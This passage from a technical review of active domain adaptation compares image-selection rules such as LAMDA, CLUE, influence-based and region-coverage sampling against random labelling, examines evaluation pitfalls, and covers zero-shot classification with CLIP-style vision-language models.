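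MMD²(X, T) = (1/|X|²) Σ k(x, x′) − (2/(|X||T|)) Σ k(x, t) + (1/|T|²) Σ k(t, t′)

The first sum runs over all pairs of chosen images, the second over all pairs of one chosen and one target image, and the third over all pairs of target images. The kernel k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖²) is 1 for images with identical features and close to 0 for images with very different features. The first term is lower when the chosen images differ from one another, and the second lowers the total when the chosen images resemble many target images. The third doesn't depend on which images are chosen.

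Suppose 80% of the target images are at one point in feature space and 20% are at another, far away. If a share *a* of the chosen images is at the first point, MMD² is 2(*a* − 0.8)². Choosing one image from each point gives 0.18, while choosing four from the first and one from the second gives 0. One image from each point is enough for the k-medoids rule, but MMD also depends on how many images are at each point, so it is better suited to estimating class proportions.

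Each of LAMDA's five rounds works as follows:

1. Add the target image that lowers the MMD most to the set of prototypes.
2. If the network's margin for that image is above 0.8, give it a pseudo-label. Otherwise, have a person label it.
3. Repeat until people have labelled as many images as the round's budget allows, here 2% of the target training images.
4. Estimate each class's share of the target from all the prototypes.
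5. Draw source images for training with weights equal to the estimated target share of their class divided by its source share.
6. Train on the labelled images from both domains with cross-entropy and domain-adversarial training.

The pseudo-labels serve only for the estimate in step 4, and the network does not train on them. The estimated share of class *c* is

(human labels for c + sum of the probabilities of pseudo-labels for c + 1) / (the same total over all classes)

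Adding 1 to each class's count ensures that no class gets a share of zero. In the example with bowls and vases, suppose people label 5 bowls and 15 vases, and the network pseudo-labels 1 bowl and 29 vases, each with a probability of 0.95. The estimated share of bowls is (5 + 0.95 + 1) / (20 + 28.5 + 2) = 14%, compared with a true share of 10%. The human labels alone would give 25%, because people label only the uncertain images and bowls are overrepresented among them.

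LAMDA also uses a cosine classifier, which divides each class's weight vector by its length so that only its direction matters. In an ordinary classification head, classes that were common in the source tend to have longer weight vectors, which raises their scores. The transport weights of Guo and colleagues may also partly correct class proportions, because a source image from a class that is rare in the target tends to have few target images near it.

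### The contribution of each part of LAMDA

Hwang and colleagues added the parts one at a time, using a ResNet-50 backbone and labels for 10% of the target training images. The first row uses randomly selected images and ordinary domain-adversarial training.

| Method | Office-Home | Gain | OfficeHome-RSUT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random images | 73.3% | | 63.6% | |
| Prototype sampling | 77.1% | 3.8 | 67.3% | 3.7 |
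| Adding matched class proportions | 79.8% | 2.7 | 74.1% | 6.8 |
| Adding the cosine classifier | 81.9% | 2.1 | 75.8% | 1.7 |

Choosing prototypes mattered most on Office-Home, while matching class proportions mattered most on OfficeHome-RSUT. Over three runs, matching raised accuracy by 5 to 9 points on all six RSUT shifts. The cosine classifier's gain on RSUT is less certain because it was 1.3 points in those runs, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.8.

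The gain from choosing prototypes may be smaller than it looks, because on both datasets Hwang and colleagues test on all the target images, including the roughly 9% whose labels the network trained on. If those images were chosen at random and the network would have got 27% of them wrong without their labels, getting them all right adds about 2.4 points to its accuracy. If they were chosen because the network was uncertain about them, and it would have got half of them wrong, getting them all right adds 4.5 points. The gain from matching is less affected, because both rows choose images by the same rule.

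Another test on Office-Home measured the effect of each part of LAMDA's selection rule. When people labelled every prototype, accuracy was 77.9%. Having them label only the uncertain prototypes raised it to 80.3%, and also counting the pseudo-labelled prototypes when estimating class proportions raised it to 82.0%. On RSUT, when people labelled every prototype, accuracy was only 1.1 points lower than with the full method. Varying the margin threshold between 0.7 and 0.9 changed accuracy by less than a point.

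Hwang and colleagues compared how well the labels gathered by different sampling strategies estimate class proportions on Office-Home's shift from Real-World to Product. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the estimated and true proportions are identical. LAMDA's estimate was the closest, followed by random sampling. Three earlier strategies did worse than random sampling: TQS, CLUE and S³VAADA, which combines diversity with sensitivity to small changes in the image. These three strategies avoid images the network finds easy, so classes that transfer well are underrepresented among the labels.

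Estimating the target's class proportions from the source-trained network's predictions for every target image gave a result further from the true proportions than the source's own proportions were. Matching to an inaccurate estimate reduced accuracy, whereas matching to LAMDA's estimate gave about the same accuracy as matching to the true proportions. All of these comparisons come from a single shift, in which the class proportions were not deliberately reversed.

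LAMDA also assumes that the images available for labelling have the same class proportions as those the classifier will later see. This assumption can fail in a factory that stores mainly pictures of faulty products. *Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift* (Combes, Coeurjolly and Derville, 2026) tested the effect of such a mismatch on the related task of marking defective pixels. Entropy and core-set selection usually beat random choice even when faulty images were rare, but they lost efficiency when the stored images contained a much larger share of faults than the test images.

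### Neglected classes

Matching class proportions doesn't ensure that every class improves. If 60 of 65 classes gain 5 points of accuracy each and the other 5 lose 20 points each, mean per-class accuracy still rises by 3.1 points. Xiao, Gu and Liu (2024), in *Category-Aware Active Domain Adaptation*, found a similar pattern when they used CLUE to adapt from Art to Clipart. CLUE selected five images of fans, which the network already recognised fairly well, and accuracy on fans rose. It selected no erasers, and accuracy on erasers fell from a low level to almost zero.

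The likely causes are the small rounds, of only 44 images on Clipart, and CLUE's tendency to miss confident mistakes.

Xiao and colleagues therefore choose images for one class at a time. They keep the backbone fixed after DANN training and, for each class, train a logistic regression that answers only whether an image belongs to that class. To decide which images would improve it most, they use influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on a validation set would change if a training example were removed. With the sign chosen so that helpful examples have positive values, the influence of an example x is

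I(x) = ∇L_v · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x)

Here ∇ℓ(x) is the gradient of the example's loss, ∇L_v is the gradient of the validation loss, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Influence is high when changing the weights to fit the example also lowers the validation loss.

The formula requires the example's label, which the unlabelled images lack. Xiao and colleagues compute the influence of each labelled example and train a second model to predict influence from the features alone. They use this model to rank the unlabelled target images by predicted influence, keep the top images, five times as many as they can label, and label a random fifth of those. The validation set consists of the target images labelled so far, so it is very small at first.

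Labels for other classes also improve accuracy on a class. On the shift from Product to Art, accuracy on erasers and lamp shades rose by more than 50 points, although fewer than 20% of the images labelled for each class belonged to it. The gain from using positive and negative examples together was larger than the sum of the gains from using each alone.

### Region coverage

Nguyen Huynh and Ta, who published their method in October 2026, argue that influence scores have two weaknesses. The scores depend on a classifier that is unreliable in early rounds, and similar images get similar scores, so the chosen images can cluster together. For batteries and trash cans in Clipart, they show that the influence method picked mostly images near the centre of each class.

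Their rule instead rewards images that resemble parts of the target set not yet covered by labelled examples of the class. An unlabelled image's coverage is its highest similarity h to any of those examples, and the score of a candidate x is

s(x) = average over unlabelled images xᵢ of U(xᵢ) · max(0, h(xᵢ, x) − coverage of xᵢ)

U(xᵢ) is the entropy of the class's yes-or-no prediction for xᵢ, measured so that its maximum is 1. If a candidate raises coverage from 0.2 to 0.8 for an image with an entropy of 0.1, it contributes 0.06. If it raises coverage from 0.7 to 0.8 for an image with an entropy of 1, it contributes 0.10.

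Much of the improvement over influence selection comes from the entropy weights. On the shift from Real-World to Product, influence selection reached 74.2%, coverage without the weights 80.8%, and coverage with them 95.0%. The weights probably matter because the average runs over all the unlabelled images, not just those of the class in question, so without them the rule gains most by covering images that obviously belong to other classes. Consistent with this, Nguyen Huynh and Ta found that the unweighted rule mostly picked images with near-zero entropy.

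### What a separate classifier per class changes

The table gives average accuracies from both papers. "Likely members" is a simple rule that labels the images most likely to belong to the class.

| Images to label | Office-Home | DomainNet, 126 classes | VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (DANN) | 48.6% | 41.4% | 47.8% |
| Random | 59.4% | 44.0% | 54.2% |
| CLUE | 64.7% | 46.5% | 58.5% |
| Likely members | 76.1% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
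| Influence | 79.3% | 57.8% | 66.7% |
| Region coverage | 87.7% | 83.9% | 79.4% |

These figures cannot be compared with the other accuracies on these datasets because they come from a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class, scored only on images of that class. A classifier that always answered "yes" would score 100%, so interpreting the scores also requires the number of false alarms.

Xiao and colleagues checked this on the shift from Clipart to Product. Accuracy on images of other classes fell for 15 of the 65 classifiers, by at most 0.33 points. Product has about 4,370 images outside any one class, so a 0.33-point drop means about 14 extra false alarms, while an average class has only 68 images. A modified rule that skips images predicted to harm the other classes removed the drop for 13 of the 15 classifiers. In their tables, Nguyen Huynh and Ta report only the accuracy on each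 class's own images, so their much higher scores could come with more false alarms.

The protocol also favours rules that target a class. A random 5% of Clipart contains about three images of an average class, which gives a yes-or-no classifier few positive examples. Labelling images that were likely to belong to the target class gained 11 points over CLUE on Office-Home, and influence functions added only 3 more.

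Nguyen Huynh and Ta probably reused Xiao and colleagues' figures for the other methods in their region-coverage results, since the two sets match to the second decimal place on every shift. Region coverage's 26-point lead over influence selection on DomainNet may therefore partly reflect a different backbone or training run.

Each classifier also has its own labelling budget. On Clipart, which has only 4,365 images, a 5% budget is about 218 images per classifier, or about 14,000 yes-or-no answers for all 65 classes. Naming the object in every image once would take fewer answers and would label all the classes. Category-aware selection can still save labels when only a few important classes need to improve, such as pedestrians in a driving system.

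## Sampling strategies compared with random choice

Active domain adaptation can raise accuracy through the target labels themselves, a good choice of images to label, or a better training method. Labelling random images and training on them in the same way makes it possible to separate these gains.

### Labels, choice and training

Prabhu et al. and Sun et al. both ran this comparison with two training methods, fine-tuning and minimax entropy (MME). In the table, "chosen" means chosen by CLUE on DomainNet and by LADA's rule on the other two datasets. The DomainNet figures are averages over four shifts.

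| Images and training | DomainNet, 1,000 labels | DomainNet, 5,000 labels | Office-Home, 5% | VisDA, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, fine-tuning | 39.5% | 47.5% | 69.6% | 81.6% |
| Chosen, fine-tuning | 40.7% | 48.6% | 75.3% | 85.8% |
| Random, MME | 42.1% | 49.8% | 74.6% | 86.8% |
| Chosen, MME | 43.1% | 51.3% | 78.2% | 89.7% |

Source-only accuracy on the four DomainNet shifts averages 29.4%, and CLUE with MME raises it by 21.9 points using 5,000 labels. Fine-tuning on labels for randomly chosen images accounts for 18.1 of those points, switching from fine-tuning to MME adds 2.3, and choosing the images with CLUE instead of at random adds 1.5.

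Choosing which images to label matters more on the other two datasets, but the training method can provide some of the same gain. On Office-Home, LADA's sampling rule adds 5.7 points over random choice with fine-tuning, but 3.6 with MME. On VisDA, training with MME on randomly chosen images beat every sampling rule that Sun and colleagues combined with fine-tuning.

Zheng and colleagues made a similar comparison with several source domains and labels for only 1% of the target images (24 to 44 on Office-Home). Their rule, GALA, clusters the target images and picks one uncertain image per cluster, choosing images that look unlike the source images. The last three training methods in the table were designed for several source domains.

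| Training method, Office-Home | No target labels | 1% random | 1% chosen by GALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-50 | 68.8% | 73.8% | 76.8% |
| DANN | 69.4% | 72.5% | 76.7% |
| M³SDA | 71.4% | 75.7% | 80.1% |
| SIG | 77.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| CSR | 80.1% | 80.4% | 84.4% |

Without target labels, CSR scores 11.3 points higher than the plain network. Labeling randomly chosen target images adds 5.0 points to the plain network but only 0.3 to CSR. GALA's lead over random choice stays between 3.0 and 4.4 points across training methods, so choosing images well still helped here even when labeling random ones added almost nothing.

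The DomainNet results from the same paper are harder to interpret. M³SDA reaches 42.6% accuracy with no target labels, 52.5% with random labels and 61.5% with GALA, compared with 65.7% for full supervision. The plain ResNet-101 reaches 32.9%, 42.2% and 46.3% in the same three settings. But the 32.9% seems to come from the 2018 DomainNet paper, so different training may account for part of the 9.3-point gain from random labels. On clip art, about 335 random labels for 345 classes appear to add 13.9 points, while 1,000 random labels added 10.9 in Prabhu and colleagues' test with photographs as the source.

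The random baseline on sketches also looks wrong. With the plain network, labeling randomly chosen images raises accuracy on sketches from 33.7% to only 36.9%, while GALA reaches 54.8%. With DANN, random choice reaches 53.0%. Without sketches, GALA's average lead over random choice on the plain network falls from 4.1 points to 1.3, and five of the seven rival rules do worse than random choice.

### The rules side by side

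The next table compares the rules under MME. Prabhu and colleagues ran the DomainNet tests, using 2,000 labels, and Sun and colleagues ran the others, using labels for 5% of the target data.

| Rule | DomainNet | Office-31 | Office-Home | VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 45.7% | 89.7% | 74.6% | 86.8% |
| Entropy | 43.5% | 92.2% | 76.7% | 89.8% |
| Margin | 45.5% | 92.7% | 76.9% | 89.8% |
| Core-set | 44.5% | 89.9% | 74.0% | not reported |
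| BADGE | 46.0% | 92.7% | 77.3% | 89.6% |
| AADA | not run | 92.0% | 76.9% | 89.7% |
| CLUE | 46.8% | 92.6% | 76.7% | 88.7% |
| LADA's rule | not run | 93.6% | 78.2% | 89.7% |

On Office-Home, entropy, margin, BADGE, AADA and CLUE score within 0.6 points of one another and at least 2.1 points above random choice, so switching from one of them to another would gain little. With fine-tuning, the five are within 0.8 points of one another.

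CLUE leads on DomainNet in the paper that introduced it, but in Sun and colleagues' tests it only ties with entropy on Office-Home and is the weakest of the listed active rules on VisDA. LADA's rule leads on Office-31 and Office-Home, also in its own paper. These leads are weaker evidence than leads in someone else's tests, because researchers usually know best how to set up their own rule.

### How many labels choosing saves

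A lead in accuracy matters to someone paying for annotation because it means fewer labels for the same result. With 2,000 labels and MME, CLUE reaches 46.8% on DomainNet. Random choice reaches 45.7% with 2,000 labels and 49.8% with 5,000. A straight line between those two points crosses 46.8% at

2,000 + 3,000 × (46.8 − 45.7) / (49.8 − 45.7) ≈ 2,800 labels.

This is an upper limit, because accuracy rises more slowly as labels accumulate, so the true curve lies above the line. If accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of labels, the estimate is about 2,560 labels. Choosing which images to label therefore saves about 22% to 29% of the labels.

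The next table applies the same straight-line method to single shifts. All the rows are for CLUE with MME.

| Shift | Labels chosen by CLUE | Random labels for the same accuracy | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers to handwritten digits | 60 | at most 124 | at most 52% |
| DSLR to Amazon | 60 | at most 102 | at most 41% |
| Photographs to clip art | 2,000 | at most 3,000 | at most 33% |
| Clip art to sketches | 2,000 | at most 3,900 | at most 49% |
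| Sketches to paintings | 2,000 | at most 3,400 | at most 42% |
| Clip art to Quickdraw | 2,000 | at most 2,300 | at most 13% |

The number of labels CLUE saves depends on both its accuracy lead and how quickly random labels raise accuracy. On Quickdraw, random labels still raise accuracy quickly, so CLUE's 0.8-point lead saves only about 300 labels. On sketches, 1,000 more random labels add only 0.6 points, so its 1.2-point lead saves up to 1,900. An error of half a point in either accuracy would change the sketch estimate by about 800 labels. Prabhu and colleagues also tuned CLUE's temperature on the sketch shift.

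The roughly twofold saving in labels on digits agrees with an earlier result from Su and colleagues, in which AADA reached 95% accuracy with 160 labels and random choice needed about twice as many. With 1,000 labels, both reached 97.5%. On the shift from DSLR to Amazon, AADA reached 85% with 800 labels, over 40% of the images available for labelling, while random choice needed 1,000.

On Office-Home, Sun and colleagues report results for five rules with 5% and 10% of the target labelled. With fine-tuning, doubling the labels added 5.4 to 6.6 points. If random choice gains about 6 points from a doubling, entropy's 3.1-point lead at 5% equals the gain from about 40% more labels, and the 5.7-point lead of LADA's rule equals the gain from nearly twice as many. Both estimates are probably too high because of the images used to measure accuracy.

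### Why entropy loses on DomainNet and wins on Office-Home and VisDA

Entropy sampling does worse than random choice on DomainNet and better on Office-Home and VisDA. Two possible explanations are too few labels per class and a hard shift, on which the network is often wrong. The table lists the MME results used to test both explanations. Its last column is entropy's accuracy minus that of random choice.

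| Task | Labels per class | Accuracy with random choice | Entropy's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art to Quickdraw | 14.5 | 38.1% | −5.3 |
| Sketches to paintings | 14.5 | 47.8% | −0.6 |
| Clip art to sketches | 14.5 | 49.7% | −1.2 |
| Photographs to clip art | 2.9 | 55.2% | −1.4 |
| Photographs to clip art | 14.5 | 63.5% | +0.9 |
| Office-Home, Clipart as target | 3.4 | 64.2% | +0.6 |
| Office-Home, other targets | 1.9 to 3.4 | 78.0% | +2.6 |
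| VisDA | 231 | 86.8% | +3.0 |

The network's accuracy fits the pattern much better than the number of labels per class. Entropy beats random choice in every row where random choice scores above 60% and loses in every row where it scores below. The number of labels does not explain this, since entropy wins on Office-Home with about three labels per class and loses on three of the four DomainNet shifts with more than fourteen. The Office-Home rows are easier to compare because they come from one team with one set-up, and among them entropy's lead is smallest on Clipart, the hardest target.

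Results without domain shift support the same conclusion. In *Active Learning with Expected Error Reduction* (2022), Mussmann, Reisler and colleagues trained a VGG16 on seven datasets, with ten runs each and a separate test set. The accuracies below are averages over all labelling rounds.

| Dataset, no shift | Classes | Random | Entropy | Entropy's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 62 | 35.10% | 34.75% | −0.35 |
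| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 43.83% | 42.68% | −1.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 80.65% | 81.66% | +1.01 |
| iWildCam | 182 | 88.03% | 91.57% | +3.54 |
| SVHN | 10 | 90.41% | 91.80% | +1.39 |
| MNIST | 10 | 96.23% | 97.28% | +1.05 |
| Camelyon17 | 2 | 97.02% | 98.13% | +1.11 |

Entropy sampling does worse than random choice only on the two datasets where the network misclassifies more than half of the images, although on FMoW the gap is within the spread between runs. The number of classes cannot fully explain this, because entropy sampling has its largest lead on iWildCam, which has the most classes.

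Low accuracy could hurt entropy sampling in several ways. An inaccurate network is uncertain about much of the pool, so high entropy no longer singles out the images near a class boundary. DomainNet's wrong labels may add to the problem, since an image that could belong to two classes is likely to have both high entropy and an unreliable label. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Divide and Adapt* that training on the most difficult images makes learning unstable when the domain gap is large. Their method labels uncertain images whose features resemble a different class from the predicted one. It holds back images with the same mismatch but a confident prediction until the network has improved. Other methods might prioritize these images, because they are probably confident mistakes whose labels would change the network most.

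Two of Prabhu and colleagues' results do not fit the accuracy explanation. On the digits, random choice with MME reaches 85.5% with 30 labels, and entropy trails it by 4.2 points. With 150 labels, entropy still trails by 1.1 points. Entropy is probably picking near-copies, because MNIST has about 6,000 training images per digit, while an Office-Home domain has at most about 70 per class. Having few labels per class therefore does matter when the pool contains many similar images.

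The other exception is the shift from DSLR to Amazon, which both teams tested with nearly the same number of labels in five rounds.

| DSLR to Amazon, MME | Labels | Random | Entropy | Entropy's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prabhu and colleagues, ResNet-34 | 150 | 70.0% | 66.2% | −3.8 |
| Sun and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 141 | 78.1% | 81.8% | +3.7 |

Here entropy sampling's lead over random choice differs by 7.5 points, even though the shift and the number of labels per class are the same. The backbone and training settings differ, and the test images probably do too.

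### Testing on images with known labels

Prabhu and colleagues measure accuracy on a separate test split. Hwang and colleagues include the labelled target images in their tests of LAMDA on every dataset except DomainNet, and present this as the usual practice. Sun and colleagues describe no separate test split for Office-31, Office-Home or VisDA, so they probably also include the labelled images in their tests.

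This convention raises the reported accuracy by about *b* × *e*, where *b* is the share of target images that are labeled and *e* is the share of those images that the network would have misclassified without the labels.

On Office-Home with fine-tuning and *b* = 5%, random images have an *e* of about 32%, which adds 1.6 points. If the network would have got 60% of the entropy-chosen images wrong, they add 3.0 points, so the convention accounts for 1.4 points of entropy's 3.1-point lead over random choice. It would account for the whole lead only if *e* were about 94% for the entropy-chosen images. On VisDA, even an *e* of 100% could not quite explain entropy's 4.1-point lead. Some of the advantage of choosing images is therefore real, but an unknown part would disappear on new images from the same domain.

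The convention could explain at most about 4 of the 7.5 points on the DSLR-to-Amazon shift. Some of the rest may come from how each team weighted the source images. On DomainNet, Prabhu and colleagues gave the source loss a tenth of the weight of the target loss, while Sun and colleagues weighted the two equally in fine-tuning. Source images cover every class, so they may stabilize training when entropy sampling selects a class-imbalanced batch, though neither team tested this.

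### One method, very different scores

CLUE's published results on Office-Home depend heavily on who ran it and how they trained the network. The LAMDA paper (Hwang et al.) and Sun et al. both use a ResNet-50.

| Who ran CLUE | Training method | Target labels | CLUE | Random, same training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 5% | 72.8% | 69.6% |
| Sun and colleagues | MME | 5% | 76.7% | 74.6% |
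| Sun and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 10% | 78.7% | not reported |
| Hwang and colleagues | MME | 10% | 69.9% | not reported |
| Hwang and colleagues | DANN | 10% | 76.4% | 73.3% |
| Hwang and colleagues | Minimum class confusion | 10% | 83.2% | not reported |

With MME, CLUE scores 6.8 points lower in Hwang and colleagues' runs than in Sun and colleagues', despite having twice as many labels. Hwang and colleagues used the official code and the original paper's settings, and tuned only the settings that the paper didn't state. The original settings may not suit Office-Home. On DomainNet, Prabhu and colleagues trained in batches of 64 for 20 epochs per round, where an epoch is one pass over the labelled target images. With 500 labels, that gives 160 updates in the first round. A 2% round on Office-Home's Art domain has about 44 labels, which fit in one batch, so the same settings give only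 20 updates.

The results for each target domain support this explanation. CLUE scores 15 points lower on average than in Sun and colleagues' runs when the target is Art, the smallest domain, and between 3 and 6 points lower when it is one of the others. Copying a competing method's settings from a different dataset can therefore put that method at a disadvantage, even if everyone uses the official code.

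Later work has also repeated the low figure. Sun and colleagues got 78.7% when they ran CLUE with fine-tuning and 10% of the labels, but in a separate comparison with semi-supervised methods they list 69.9% for CLUE, copied from Hwang and colleagues. LADA scores 84.2% in that comparison, so it leads CLUE by 14.3 points with the copied figure and by 5.5 with the one from their own run.

Hwang and colleagues' results with random selection show how much the training method matters. With DANN and 10% of the labels, random selection reaches 86.7% accuracy on VisDA, while CLUE with MME reaches 83.3%. With DANN, CLUE reaches 88.6%, 1.9 points above random selection. On DomainNet, CLUE with DANN leads random selection by 1.0 point (52.3% against 51.3%), close to the lead that Prabhu and colleagues found.

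Validation also requires labels that the labeling budget does not count. Hwang and colleagues set aside 10% of each dataset for validation and selected each model by its accuracy there. If these are target images, model selection used slightly more target labels (10% of the dataset) than training did (10% of the remaining 90%, or 9%). Every method in their comparison had these extra labels, so they affect the ranking less than they affect the claim that 10% of the labels is enough.

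### Results on WILDS

Mussmann and colleagues also ran tests under domain shift on three WILDS datasets, which contain camera-trap, satellite and tissue images. The network started with 20,000 labelled source images and received labels for 1,000 target images in each of 20 rounds, drawn from a pool of about 100,000. These budgets are much larger than those in most domain adaptation papers. Camelyon17 has two classes, so 20,000 target labels amount to 10,000 per class.

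MELL picks the images whose labels should most reduce the expected loss on a separate set of unlabelled target images. In the paper that introduced MELL, a win means that two methods' average accuracies differ by more than the sum of their standard deviations. Over seven datasets, each tested with and without shift, MELL beat random choice in 10 of 14 experiments and tied in the other four. The published results without shift show six wins and one tie, which leaves four wins and three ties under shift. MELL's advantage over random choice was therefore less reliable under shift, even though the rule is designed to focus on the target.

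On Camelyon17 under shift, entropy sampling and BADGE both beat MELL. This fits the earlier pattern, since a network with two classes and thousands of labels is likely to be accurate. BADGE is slow when there are many classes, and it did not finish on iWildCam or FMoW within 14 days. Mussmann and colleagues also regrouped the images, so their shifts differ from the official WILDS ones. For Camelyon17, they used two of the five hospital groups as the source and three as the target.

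### Variation between runs

Most of the leads in this section are small, and most of the experiments used few runs. Prabhu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues ran each experiment three times, and Su and colleagues ran theirs five times on the digits. If two methods each have a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs, their averages over three runs must differ by about 1.1 points to be significantly different in an ordinary *t*-test at the 5% level. The threshold is about 0.5 points with ten runs and about 0.2 with fifty. A standard deviation of 0.5 is plausible, since Prabhu and colleagues report values from 0.1 to 1.4 points for CLUE and BADGE on the digits and Office-31.

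By that standard, CLUE's lead of 1.0 to 1.5 points over random choice would be doubtful on any single DomainNet shift, but it is more convincing because it appears on all four shifts and at all three published budgets, with both fine-tuning and MME. On Office-Home, the five rules are within 0.6 points of each other, which is too close to rank them.

In ordinary active learning, results from only a few runs can be misleading. *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning* (Werner, Burchert and colleagues, 2024) ran margin sampling 100 times on the Splice dataset, then drew groups of runs at random and treated each group as a separate published experiment. Margin sampling is better than random choice on Splice on average, but with groups of three or five runs, some of the simulated experiments put it below random choice and others put it well above. With groups of fifty, all of them came close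 to the true average.

They then compared the main active learning rules on images, text and tabular data, with 50 runs each and no domain shift. No rule was best everywhere. Margin sampling did best on text and tabular data, but least confidence was significantly better on images. When they repeated the analysis with three runs drawn at random, the overall ranking changed from draw to draw. All but one of the rules they considered had been introduced in a paper that claimed the best results to date.

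Werner and colleagues also estimated how well an ideal rule could do. At each step, their "oracle" tries a small sample of candidate images, checks how much each one improves accuracy on the test set, and keeps the best. It can't be used in practice because it needs the test labels, but it beat every real rule by at least 5%. Choosing images could therefore achieve more than the small gains over random choice that real rules produced, at least without domain shift.

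## Active labelling with vision-language models

The sampling strategies compared so far start from a network that learned its classes from labelled source images. A vision-language model, which learns from images paired with text, can classify target images without any labelled images for the task. This leaves less room for labelling to improve accuracy, and the images most worth labelling may differ from those the earlier strategies would select.

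### Matching images to class names

CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce vectors of the same length. Training adjusts the encoders so that an image's vector points in nearly the same direction as the vector of its own caption, and away from those of other captions. Li and colleagues describe how this yields a classifier without any task labels:

1. Write a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a mug", and run it through the text encoder to get a vector μ_c.
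2. Run the image through the image encoder to get a vector f.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between f and each μ_c, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
4. Divide the similarities by a small temperature τ and apply the softmax function:

P(c) = exp(cos(f, μ_c)/τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(f, μₖ)/τ)

If an image has similarities of 0.28 to "mug", 0.26 to "bottle" and 0.22 to "lamp", a temperature of 0.01 gives probabilities of 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002. Researchers call this zero-shot classification. The wording of the sentences affects the result, and *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) describes the common remedy of combining several sentences per class.

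Zero-shot classification has no source domain in the usual sense, because the reference point for "mug" comes from text instead of labelled photographs. The relevant shift is between the target and the web data used to train CLIP. The web contains photographs, cartoons and posters of mugs, often with the word "mug" in the caption, and training moves their image vectors towards similar text vectors. A clip-art mug is therefore probably much less new to CLIP than to a network trained only on ImageNet's photographs. This is an inference from where CLIP does well and badly, not the result of a controlled experiment, and some of the benchmark images may have been in the web data.

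### Accuracy before any labels

On Office-Home, CLIP with a ResNet-50 backbone gets 71.8% accuracy without labels from any of the four domains. In the same comparison by Li and colleagues, the best method that starts from an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 gets 78.2%, using all the source labels and labels for 5% of the target data. That method combines LADA's selection rule with minimax entropy. Sun and colleagues' full LADA training procedure got 80.0%. A larger CLIP model with a ViT-B backbone gets 82.4% without labels.

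The results differ widely between domains, which the average doesn't show. The CLIP ResNet-50 gets 82.3% on Real-World, only 1.4 points below LADA's rule, but 51.7% on Clipart, almost 16 points below it. Labels could therefore still improve accuracy a lot on Clipart.

On DomainNet, zero-shot CLIP comes close to networks trained on the target domain. The first column of the table repeats the full-target reference results from the DomainNet paper. The ResNet-101 figures for CLIP come from Li and colleagues, and the ViT-B/32 figures come from *Ramen* (2026).

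| Target domain | ImageNet ResNet-101, all target labels | CLIP ResNet-101, no labels | CLIP ViT-B/32, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 69.3% | 61.3% | 67.6% |
| Sketches | 60.7% | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Paintings | 66.3% | 56.1% | 62.7% |
| Quickdraw | 66.8% | 10.3% | 12.8% |

CLIP's ResNet-101 gets 42.0% accuracy on infographics, compared with 36.1% for a ResNet-152 trained on infographics. Part of the reason may be that infographics often contain the name of the thing they show, and CLIP can read some text. Quickdraw is the exception, and *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (2025) attributes CLIP's low accuracy there to a large difference between the doodles and CLIP's training data.

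CLIP largely avoids the shift from renderings to photographs because it isn't trained on the renderings. Zero-shot CLIP with a ResNet-101 recognises 65.7% of the people and 83.9% of the bicycles in VisDA's COCO photographs, while an AlexNet trained on the renderings recognises less than 4% of either.

### The strongest models of 2025 and 2026

Newer encoders are much better than the original CLIP at naming objects in unfamiliar styles. The next table compares two kinds of classifier, one that matches images to class names and one that is a linear layer trained on ImageNet's photographs, on top of a frozen backbone. The CLIP figures come from *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (Bang, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), the figures for SigLIP 2 with class names from *Perception Encoder* (2025), and the rest from *DINOv3* (2025).

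| Model | Classifier | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Class names | 63.5% | 75.4% | 44.1% |
| SigLIP 2 | Class names | 85.0% | 96.6% | 77.4% |
| SigLIP 2 | Trained on photographs | 89.1% | 92.2% | 71.8% |
| Perception Encoder | Trained on photographs | 89.3% | 92.2% | 71.9% |
| DINOv3 | Trained on photographs | 88.4% | 91.1% | 71.3% |
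| DINOv2 | Trained on photographs | 87.3% | 81.1% | 65.4% |

ImageNet-R has only 200 classes, so its column is not comparable with the others, but the two SigLIP 2 rows can be compared within each column. Training a classifier on more than a million labelled photographs raised SigLIP 2's accuracy by 4.1 points on photographs but lowered it by 4.4 points on renditions and 5.6 on sketches. The exact differences are uncertain because the two tests used different image sizes. Still, labelled source images seem to fit the classifier to the source's style, even when the backbone handles other styles well.

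DINOv3 learns from images alone and scores within about a point of SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder when all three have a trained classifier. The variety and number of training images may therefore matter more than the text for these shifts. A model still needs captions to classify without labelled examples. *Perception Encoder* reports that its model beats SigLIP 2 at matching images to class names, on average over the ImageNet variants.

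Chat models that accept images can also classify them. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled 31,250 ImageNet validation images because many of the original labels were wrong or incomplete. They either gave each chat model the full list of 1,000 class names or let it answer freely, and mapped answers outside the list to the nearest class name. On the new labels, GPT-4o reached 82.4% accuracy, SigLIP 2 reached 87.1% by matching images to class names, and EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet's labels, reached 90.0%. GPT-4o had scored 76.4% on the original labels, so label errors explained much of its deficit.

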